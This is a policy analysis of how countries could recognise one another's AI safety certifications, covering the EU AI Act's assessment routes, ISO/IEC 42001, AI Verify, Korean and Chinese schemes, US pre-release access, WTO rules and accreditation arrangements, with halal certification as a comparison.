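# Cross-border mutual recognition of AI safety certifications, with lessons from halal certification

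## What does it mean for one country to accept another's safety certificate?

Mutual recognition of safety certificates means that countries admit one another's products based on checks done abroad. Governments use it for telecoms equipment, electronics and medicines, where a manufacturer would otherwise pay for much the same tests in every market. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem because several jurisdictions require proof that certain AI systems are safe or fair, and each has its own requirements. Halal certifiers, the religious or state bodies that attest that Islamic law permits a food or other product, have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

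A country can accept a foreign certificate in several ways, which differ in how much control it hands over. Telling them apart requires knowing what a certificate is based on.

### The chain behind a certificate

Every certificate begins with a requirement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be as exact as a voltage limit or as loose as "the system shall not discriminate". Whoever writes the requirement, whether a parliament, a standards committee or a religious council, decides what is good enough but does not vouch for any particular product. Showing that something meets the requirement is called conformity assessment.

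Somebody then has to gather evidence. A laboratory runs tests, using a fixed procedure to determine some characteristic of a system, such as how often a hiring tool rejects women. An auditor collects information about a product or an organisation and judges how far it meets the requirement. The tester vouches only that the system gave a particular result under that procedure, and someone else decides whether the result is good enough.

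The party vouching for a product is often a certifier, which reviews the evidence, reaches a decision and issues a statement that the product met a named requirement within a stated scope. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for statements by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user, and call a company's statement about its own product a "declaration". A certification is not by itself a legal guarantee, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirement.

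Accreditation exists because buyers rarely know whether a certifier is any good. An accreditation body examines the certifier and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. This attestation doesn't cover individual products, so an accredited certifier can still get one wrong. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, under a worldwide arrangement that a single organisation took over in January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

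The last link in the chain is the recognising authority, the government or religious body that decides whether the certificate counts in its territory. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let each member choose its own level of protection. They also forbid checks stricter than the member needs to be adequately confident that imports meet its requirements, given the risks if they do not.

For AI, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sort the chain into five levels in their technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

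| Level | What the requirements at this level govern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The AI system, or the organisation behind it | The EU's AI Act; ISO/IEC 27001 on information security |
| 4 | How a certifier assesses one particular field | ISO/IEC 42006, on auditing AI management systems |
| 3 | How a certifier carries out one type of assessment | ISO/IEC 17065, on certifying products |
| 2 | The competence a certifier must show for each activity it offers | Testing, inspection, certification |
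| 1 | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Two countries can agree on levels 1 to 4 and still disagree at level 5. For example, they may hold their accreditation bodies and certifiers to identical standards but have opposed ideas of what a hiring tool must do. Good accreditation makes a foreign certificate credible, but the certificate may still not show that the tool meets the importing country's requirements.

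### Four things a country can accept

| What the importing country accepts | Whose requirement applies | Who judges the product against it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign test report | The importing country's | The importing country's authority or certifier |
| A foreign certifier's verdict | The importing country's | The foreign certifier |
| A foreign rule as equivalent | The exporting country's | Whoever judges it in the exporting country |
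| A foreign government's approval | Usually the exporting country's | The foreign government |

Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs faces different rules in the European Union and New York City. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists such tools as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. New York's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using one unless it has had a bias audit and applicants have been notified, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law firm Fisher Phillips adds that an independent auditor checks for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex, that the employer publishes the results, and that nobody may rely on an audit for more than a year.

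The test report would be the easiest thing to accept. The seller could put the New York audit's figures into the file it keeps for European regulators, who would draw their own conclusions. Authorities with different requirements can all use such figures as technical evidence, but the figures may not be enough. The Commission's example of harm from a ranking tool mentions candidates with disabilities as well as candidates of a certain gender, and the New York audit does not cover disability. A European regulator could use the results on sex but would have to ask for more evidence.

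Accepting a foreign certifier's verdict goes further. An American firm would assess the tool against the AI Act itself, and Europe would accept the result. The AI Act allows this in *Article 39*, in the European Commission's online edition. Certifiers from a country that has an agreement with the EU may act as notified bodies (certifiers that an EU member state designates for assessments under EU law) if they meet the EU's conditions or an equivalent level.

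A hiring tool, however, may have no third-party European certificate for New York to recognise. Under the original wording of *Article 43*, the tool's provider checks its own compliance by "internal control", so no notified body issues a certificate, although the Commission may extend outside assessment to such tools later. The EU amended the article in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

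The EU could accept New York's law as equivalent only if it found that the law protects applicants as well as EU law does. A tool that is lawful in New York could then enter the EU without any assessment under the AI Act. Such a finding looks implausible, because Local Law 144 centres on one annual audit and a notice, while the AI Act also covers the provider's technical documentation, training data and quality management.

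Last, the EU could rely on a foreign government's own decision. Europe and the United States do something close to this when inspecting medicine factories, though each side first examines the other's inspectorates. The National Law Review reported that parts of that deal would take effect only in November 2017, after further assessment of the authorities on both sides. New York bans unaudited hiring tools but does not license individual ones, so the hiring tool's seller would have no government approval to show the EU.

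### The arrangements countries make

Most mutual recognition agreements deal only with the foreign certifier's verdict. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 such agreements in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the OECD, and stress that the usual one is modest. Each country recognises that named certifiers abroad are competent to apply its requirements, without changing those requirements or its aims.

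The 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, shows how mutual recognition can work. Each side has designating authorities that choose and monitor certifiers. When one side proposes a certifier, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it, and can keep it off the list by contesting its competence with documented evidence. Once listed, a European certifier may assess a product against American rules, and the United States accepts the result. Either side can later challenge a listed certifier, and the challenger can insist on suspension if the joint committees don't reach a decision within ten days at each stage. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid.

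Article 4 of the US–EU agreement states that neither side accepts the other's standards or technical regulations by signing. Under Article 15, each side keeps the right to set its own level of protection and to pull a dangerous product off the market immediately, provided it gives the other side its reasons within fifteen days. A government that signs such an agreement therefore gives up less sovereignty than the phrase "mutual recognition" suggests.

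A traditional agreement also delivers less, because it leaves the differences between the two countries' rules in place. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from those differences. The seller of the hiring tool might save the price of a second auditor, but would still have to design the tool to meet two sets of rules.

Equivalence is a finding by the importing country that a foreign rule, though different from its own, achieves the same aim and can be accepted in its place. Under Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members are asked to consider such findings favourably, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rule fulfils their own objectives. In practice, the importing country can decide product by product. Recognising rules across the board, with only narrow exceptions, is very rare. Correia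 de Brito and colleagues found two cases, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both rest on unusually deep economic and political ties.

Harmonisation removes the difference between countries' requirements by replacing them with a shared one. WTO rules encourage this by requiring members to base their regulations on international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's aim. A shared rule does not compel a country to trust a foreign laboratory, but it removes one of the main reasons for refusing. For example, Europe and the United States both follow International Maritime Organization rules for marine equipment, and they agreed that equipment certified for one market could enter the other without further testing. The deal covered 30 types of equipment, from life rafts to echo sounders,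 according to the trade publication MarineLink.

These terms overlap, and people often use them loosely. The consumer group TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) treats mutual recognition as a mechanism that can be based on harmonised rules, on rules the parties judge equivalent, or on the importing country's own standards.

A country can also accept foreign results without asking for anything in return. Japan at one point reported that it had designated seven foreign certifiers for electrical appliances, four in East Asia, two in the EU and one in the United States, outside any mutual agreement. It found this more practical than negotiating a treaty. Correia de Brito and colleagues warn that the choice can look arbitrary without clear criteria, and that certifiers left off the list lose business. They also think one-sided acceptance suits developing countries, which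 can rely on a certifier's reputation or accreditation, but they found no data on how often countries do this. A country can instead accept the supplier's own declaration, which removes the need for a certifier and relies on inspections after sale, liability and fines.

### Why recognition does not pass along a chain

The United States does not automatically accept Japanese certifiers just because it accepts European ones and Europe accepts Japanese ones. Under Article 19 of the US–EU agreement, one party's agreements with a third country have no force for the other party unless both parties agree in writing. The United States copied the clause into its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

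The clause has practical reasons behind it as well as legal caution. When Europe accepts a Japanese certifier, it has satisfied itself that the firm knows European requirements, but the firm may not know American ones. American officials have examined how Europe supervises its own certifiers, but they haven't examined Japan's supervision. Europe may also have accepted a lower degree of assurance than an American agency would want.

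Correia de Brito and colleagues note that many mutual recognition agreements have no rules of origin, so a manufacturer in a third country can send its product to a certifier in a member country and use that certificate. A Japanese company, for example, could reach the American market by going to a listed European certifier.

Australia and New Zealand recognize each other's rules, so a product traded between them need only meet the rules of the place where it was made or through which it was imported. If Australia lawfully admits a product from a third country, New Zealand generally has to admit it as well. Few countries go that far, partly because each has to accept the consequences of its partner's decisions about products from other countries.

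Accreditation bodies aim for something similar for certifiers. UKAS, the British accreditation body, states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. But these arrangements are between accreditation bodies, and governments are bound by them only if they choose to be.

### Why halal is an apt comparison

Halal certification resembles AI certification in the ways that make recognition hard. The buyer cannot see the quality being certified. Nobody can tell from a chicken breast how the bird was killed, just as a job applicant cannot tell from a rejection email whether the software was fair. Authorities also disagree about what to require, which is why rival halal standards exist. Some of this disagreement is about value requirements, which rest on religious, moral or political judgements that measurement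 cannot settle. A laboratory test can detect pork in a sausage, but it cannot determine whether stunning an animal before slaughter is acceptable. Halal goods are often exported from countries with few Muslims to countries with many, so importing authorities have had to decide whose certificates to accept.

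## What AI certificates exist, and what does each one vouch for?

Some AI certificates cover how a company manages its AI work, and others cover how one system performs in a particular use. A few government procedures deal with general-purpose models, such as the large language models that developers use to build many products. People who see only the word "certified" can easily think the assessor examined more than they did.

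In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards, and write that firms are unsure which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

The review *AI Certification* describes two common ways a scheme can fail. Companies may display the symbol without meeting the scheme's requirements, or they may meet the requirements without achieving the scheme's goal. Better auditing can catch companies that don't meet the requirements, but it cannot help if the requirements themselves do little to improve safety.

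### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. A laboratory that trains large models can apply for certification, and so can a bank that buys a chatbot. Certification is voluntary and usually goes as follows:

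1. The company decides which of its activities the certificate should cover. It writes an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out.
2. It assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on people outside the company, and decides what to do about them. The standard has an annex of 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company can leave out a control if it explains why in a "statement of applicability".
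3. It puts the system into practice, audits itself and has its managers review the results.
4. A certifier reads the documents to judge whether the company is ready. In a second stage, its auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe.
5. The company corrects any serious failings. Somebody at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

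The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter audit, and carries out a fuller one before renewal.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, governs who may do this auditing. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, under which a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI technology and its risks, and sets rules for calculating how many days an audit should take. Certifiers issued the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before these additional requirements existed, so an early certificate's date helps show whether they could have applied to the audit.

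Even an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not show that a model is safe. The standard requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets the company choose them. A company that sells a hiring tool might decide that the tool may favour men by a certain margin, then record the decision, measure the margin every month and report it to the board. An auditor could ask whether the company had considered discrimination law, but the standard sets no limit of its own on the margin, and the auditor does not have to run the tool.

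The AI developer Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier, Schellman, had certified its management system. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has procedures for assessing risks and that auditors found it following them. It does not show how any of Anthropic's models performed in tests, and the company does not need a new certificate for each model it releases.

Still, one reason to certify management is that models change faster than standards committees can work, and a technical test can be out of date within months. *AI Certification* therefore recommends emphasising governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting technical criteria as the technology changes. Other things being equal, a buyer might reasonably prefer a supplier with a certified management system, but a regulator who wants to know whether a particular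 hiring tool discriminates will need to examine the tool itself.

### How the EU assesses high-risk systems

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into that class. It may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment or law enforcement. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise does not materially influence decisions. A system may also be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product.

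**Self-assessment.** Providers of most listed systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, and the July 2026 amendment to Article 43 left this rule in place. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale.

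**Assessment by a notified body.** Biometric systems face a stricter rule. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to meet the Act) or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, or a public market surveillance authority if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use it.

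Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, a notified body checks whether the provider's quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act and also examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It can obtain the training and test data. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data broke the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and the provider can apply to renew it.

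**Assessment as part of a product.** AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. The laws for most products draw on a common set of eight procedures, which differ in how far they involve an outside body. The European Union clarified in its 2026 amendment that a manufacturer need not hire a notified body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Vehicles come under separate legislation, and Jacobs and colleagues note that no assessment procedure based on the AI Act currently applies to AI in them.

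Whichever route applies, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. Both are the provider's own statements. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears with the mark. A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore normally mean that the company that made the tool has checked it, and a foreign authority would be wrong to treat the mark as an independent certificate.

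The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A system that keeps learning after it is sold does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the documentation. This exemption makes the rule workable for software, but it depends heavily on how well the provider can predict how the system will change.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, object to the Act's reliance on older product laws. Those laws identify products that were already dangerous without AI. If a product needs no outside assessment under its own law, this route does not class it as high-risk, even if AI adds a new danger. They also doubt that several of the older procedures suit AI systems. An accreditation body has an institutional interest in outside assessment, but the objection about classification follows from the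 Act's wording.

### The 2026 delay and its causes

Most of these procedures are not yet in use. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending regulation took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched in 2026 could remain in use for years without any conformity assessment under the Act.

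In its preamble to the amendment, the European Union blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. Standards turn the Act's general wording into requirements an engineer can check. CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding parts of the Act unless evidence shows otherwise.

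CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act. It covers the provider's quality management system, and standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the same presumption of conformity, although much of the company's paperwork may be reusable.

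EN 18286 has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001 because it concerns the company more than the AI system. It helps providers meet Article 17, but other articles set the requirements for the system itself. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no specifications in their place, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. Manufacturers that hoped to assess their own products will also lose that option.

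On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Who sits on the drafting committee matters because a harmonised standard can settle what a word such as "appropriate" means in practice.

Notified bodies are the other bottleneck. Before a certifier can act as one, a national authority must verify it and notify the Commission and the other member states, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification*. Many countries were not ready to do this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had named both their notifying and their market surveillance authorities. Twelve were partway there, and six had named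 neither.

The number of notified bodies under the EU AI Act is uncertain, but probably close to zero. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation could begin only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. In biometrics, the testing company DEKRA says the Dutch accreditation council made it the first certifier accredited under the Act, but it would still need official designation before it could issue certificates under the Act. Certifiers outside the EU can do the work of notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU under Article 39.

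As a stopgap, the amendment lets a notified body that already works under one of the product laws, such as the one on medical devices, also assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked that the body meets certain conditions on independence and competence. The body has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

### Tests and marks for individual systems elsewhere

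Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched a testing kit called AI Verify in 2022 and made the software open source in 2023. A company, or a tester it hires, runs technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. The company also answers questions, with supporting documents, about how it handles matters that software cannot measure, such as human oversight. Together, the tests and questions cover 11 principles. The software then produces a report that the company can keep or show to customers.

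AI Verify has no pass mark. IMDA does not define what counts as fair, and it warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. An AI Verify report is therefore a weak guarantee, though it is rather useful as technical evidence. The original tests suited programs that classify or predict from tables and images. In 2024, Singapore added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models. In 2025, it ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The pilot tested whole applications rather than the models inside them, because a model that performs well alone can fail when a hospital or bank connects it to its own documents.

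South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, provides for voluntary certification. Article 30 lets the science ministry support organisations that verify and certify AI on this basis. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must make an effort to obtain certification beforehand, and public bodies must give certified products priority when they use such systems. A company can still sell an uncertified product, but may find it harder to sell to the government. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing organisation, has certified the trustworthiness of AI products since 2023.

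A company can also ask the Korean ministry to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact. The answer settles only which legal duties apply, though a buyer abroad could mistake it for official approval.

Private firms also sell certifications. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, introduced it in 2025. Independent auditors check a company's safeguards in six areas, including security, reliability and harm to society, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. It vouches more directly for how a system behaves than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require testers to attack the product.

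The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. That gives it a reason to be strict, since lenient certificates could lead to expensive claims. But it also earns more when more companies take part, which is a reason to be lenient. It will take years of claims to tell which incentive is stronger. Insurers also care most about harms that someone can sue over, and slight discrimination against thousands of people who never learn of it may cost them nothing.

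TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, sells an early assessment of AI products against the AI Act. According to its announcement on PresseBox, this private certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle a manufacturer to use the CE mark. A manufacturer might buy it to find mistakes before the official assessment.

### Government checks on general-purpose models

General-purpose models are the hardest to certify because nobody can list everything people will do with them. No government has a settled procedure for certifying that one is safe. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed how ready 24 countries were to govern the most advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on safety evaluation and verifying compliance. The review used only public information, so it may have missed secret government tests.

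The EU supervises general-purpose AI models without certifying them. Their providers must document how they built them, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It had gained its enforcement powers three weeks earlier. When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model, the Commission is responsible for assessing the system before sale if the AI Office supervises it and the AI Act requires an outside assessment.

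China comes closer to requiring permission. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the provider tests the service and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before the national regulator decides whether to accept the filing. Accepted services appear on a public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. The rules do not cover a company that uses a model only internally.

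The tests have numerical pass marks. A 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of questions that it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals keeps a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks include discrimination and privacy violations, but also political content, so a foreign regulator cannot tell from a filing number how the model performed on the risks that matter to that regulator. The detailed results would be more useful, but they are not on the public list.

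In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

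Neither the order nor the export-control episode has publicly produced a document that another country could accept. Such a document would have to identify the model version, the requirement and the finding. Early access lets officials examine a model but does not require them to issue a verdict. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The return of Anthropic's models shows at most that the Commerce Department no longer objected to their availability. Export controls also serve American security, so Brazil or Japan could not infer from the lifting of one whether a model is safe for its own citizens. Independent evaluators also publish reviews of some frontier developers, but these reviews are not certificates.

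The table compares the main schemes as they stood in late 2026.

| Scheme | Object assessed | Assessor | Voluntary or mandatory | Validity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management | Certifier | Voluntary | Three years, with yearly audits | Whether any particular model is safe |
| EU internal control | A high-risk system with a listed use | The provider itself | Mandatory from 2 December 2027 | No fixed term; repeated after a substantial modification | Any independent check before sale |
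| EU notified-body assessment | Some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products | Notified body or, for some public uses, an authority | Mandatory where no self-assessment route is open, from December 2027 or August 2028 | At most four years for listed uses, five for products | Uses other than the one the provider intended |
| AI Verify | One AI system and the processes around it | The company or a tester it hires | Voluntary | None; the report describes the version tested | A verdict on whether the results are good enough |
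| Certification under South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI products, especially high-impact ones | Certifiers that the ministry may support | Voluntary, with an advantage in public purchasing | Depends on the certifier | A single national requirement that all certified products meet |
| China's generative AI filing | A public service and its underlying model | The provider, then the internet regulator | Mandatory for services that could influence the public | No fixed term; changes need an update | Internal company use; published test results |
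| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its operator's safeguards | Independent auditors and testers | Voluntary | One year, with quarterly tests | Official approval in any country |
| US pre-release access | The most capable models | The federal government | Voluntary under the order | No public certificate | Published requirements and findings |

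## How far have countries got in recognising one another's AI certificates?

EU member states must accept certificates from one another's notified bodies. Beyond that, no government appears to accept another's AI certificate in place of a check that its own law requires. Countries have made more progress in recognising one another's accreditation bodies, and several have tested models together, but neither obliges a regulator to accept a foreign result. World trade law encourages countries to accept foreign certificates, but its requirements are weak and may not cover much of the AI that companies sell.

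### What world trade law requires

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) deals separately with foreign rules and foreign assessments. Under Article 2.7, the provision on equivalence, members need only consider foreign rules favourably.

Suppose a Korean laboratory has tested a face-recognition camera that the manufacturer wants to sell in Brazil. Article 6.1 requires Brazil to accept the results "whenever possible", even if the laboratory followed a different procedure, provided Brazil is satisfied that the procedure gives as much assurance as its own. The two governments may need to consult first about whether the laboratory is competent and will remain so. Brazil has to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence, and the governments may agree that Brazil will accept results only from laboratories that Korea designates.

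The results must also be relevant to Brazil's requirements. If Brazil limited the difference in error rates between people with light and dark skin, but the laboratory had measured only the overall error rate, Article 6.1 would not help the manufacturer.

Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks. They can require an agreement to meet the conditions of Article 6.1 and to be likely to help trade in the products concerned. A government that declines to sign one does not break the rules.

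Article 6.1 is the strongest of these provisions because it at least states a duty. But the importing government decides whether it is satisfied, and a challenger would have to show that the government's doubts were unjustified. That would probably be hard for AI, where experts still disagree about which tests give adequate assurance.

The agreement may not apply to AI that a company delivers as a service. It covers products and how they are made, and an explanatory note in its first annex excludes services. A face-recognition company that builds its software into a camera is selling a product. If it keeps the software on its own servers and customers send in pictures, that looks more like a service, which would fall under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

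GATS has no counterpart to Article 6.1. Its Article VII allows a member to recognise certifications that a service supplier obtained abroad, but does not require it to. A member that does so for one country must give others an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar treatment.

One argument for applying the TBT agreement anyway is that the same software can pose the same risks however it reaches the customer. The AI Act covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them online, and it would be odd if trade law constrained the Act in only one of those cases. The EU treated the agreement as relevant when it notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021, but governments sometimes notify drafts out of caution, so this is weak evidence of what the law means. The wording of the annex counts against the argument, as do the services commitments of many WTO members, which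 already include data processing and other computer services.

Since starting a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998, WTO members have disagreed about how to classify software delivered electronically. No dispute panel has settled the question for AI, so a company that offers its system only online cannot count on Article 6.1.

### What the EU offers foreign certifiers

*Recital 127*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, cites the TBT agreement as a reason to make it easier to recognise assessments from competent certifiers wherever they are. It also directs the European Commission to look for suitable international instruments and, in particular, to pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

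The operative rule, Article 39, opens the work of notified bodies to certifiers from countries that have an agreement with the EU. Even then, the European Commission's consolidated text provides only that a qualified certifier "may" be authorised.

The article also accepts equivalent compliance. This is necessary because Article 31, which sets the conditions for notified bodies, first requires them to be established under the law of a member state, and a Korean certifier would not be. A foreign firm could reach the same level on Article 31's other requirements, such as independence, competence, confidentiality and liability insurance.

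If South Korea and the EU signed an agreement under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a Korean certifier would still have to apply European requirements. Certificates it issued under South Korea's AI Basic Act would gain no legal effect in the EU, because Article 39 does not provide for treating foreign rules as equivalent.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no agreement under Article 39 of the AI Act. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with countries including the United States, Japan and Australia, but the parties negotiated them for particular product sectors long before the Act existed. An American laboratory that may assess radio equipment under one of these agreements could not assess the AI inside that equipment against the Act unless the parties extended the agreement.

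Neither the EU nor foreign governments have much reason to hurry to agree on mutual recognition. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI and has few if any notified bodies in place, so a foreign government would be negotiating for access to a certification system that isn't running yet.

Large certifiers can also get around the problem by setting up a subsidiary in a member state and applying for designation there, as the British certifier BSI did in the Netherlands to keep assessing medical devices for the EU after Brexit. This does little to help a small laboratory in Nairobi or Hanoi, or a government that wants its own certifiers to gain experience.

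Even a generous agreement would not affect most high-risk AI, because providers assess these systems themselves and there is no certifier's decision to recognise. An American provider of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance as a European one can, although it must appoint a representative in the EU. An Article 39 agreement would matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment.

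### What accreditation bodies recognise

Accreditation bodies have a much broader system of recognition than governments do. They used to have two worldwide organisations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), mainly for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026. It includes accreditation bodies and other interested organisations from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

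The new organisation replaced its predecessors' two recognition arrangements with one. The IAF said at the launch that six regional groups continue to support the mutual evaluations behind the arrangement. Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, says in its *FAQ / Information* that its partners accept the certificates and reports it endorses as having the same technical validity as their own.

Whether this covers ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, depends on how specific the recognition has to be. Of the arrangement's five levels, described earlier, an accreditation body can be recognised at level 3 for supervising certifiers of management systems in general. Levels 4 and 5 add a particular field, such as information security or AI.

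The Asia-Pacific recognition arrangement covers AI management systems. APAC, the region's accreditation group, lists ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for those systems, at level 5 and ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for their auditors, at level 4 (APAC, 2025). A later overview also includes AI management systems (APAC, 2026). Accreditation bodies extend their recognition one field at a time, so some in the region may not have qualified for a listed standard.

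The worldwide position is less clear. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that in 2025 it extended its arrangement to anti-bribery systems, compliance systems, product carbon footprints and several private schemes, including one for sustainable seafood. It did not add AI. The resolutions also list dozens of accreditation bodies that widened their recognition that year, but none did so for AI.

IAF recommended that its successor take over the schemes IAF had in place at the end of 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 was published only that July, so IAF could not have used it to extend recognition to AI certificates before then. The new organisation therefore probably began without specific recognition of AI certificates, though it may have added this since.

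Even without that addition, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier has some backing abroad. Other accreditation bodies accept that the certifier's accreditor supervises management-system certifiers properly, but they have not formally agreed that it knows how to judge an AI auditor. When IAF added anti-bribery and compliance systems, it said that one accreditation and one certification could then be accepted in several markets. AI companies would presumably gain the same benefit.

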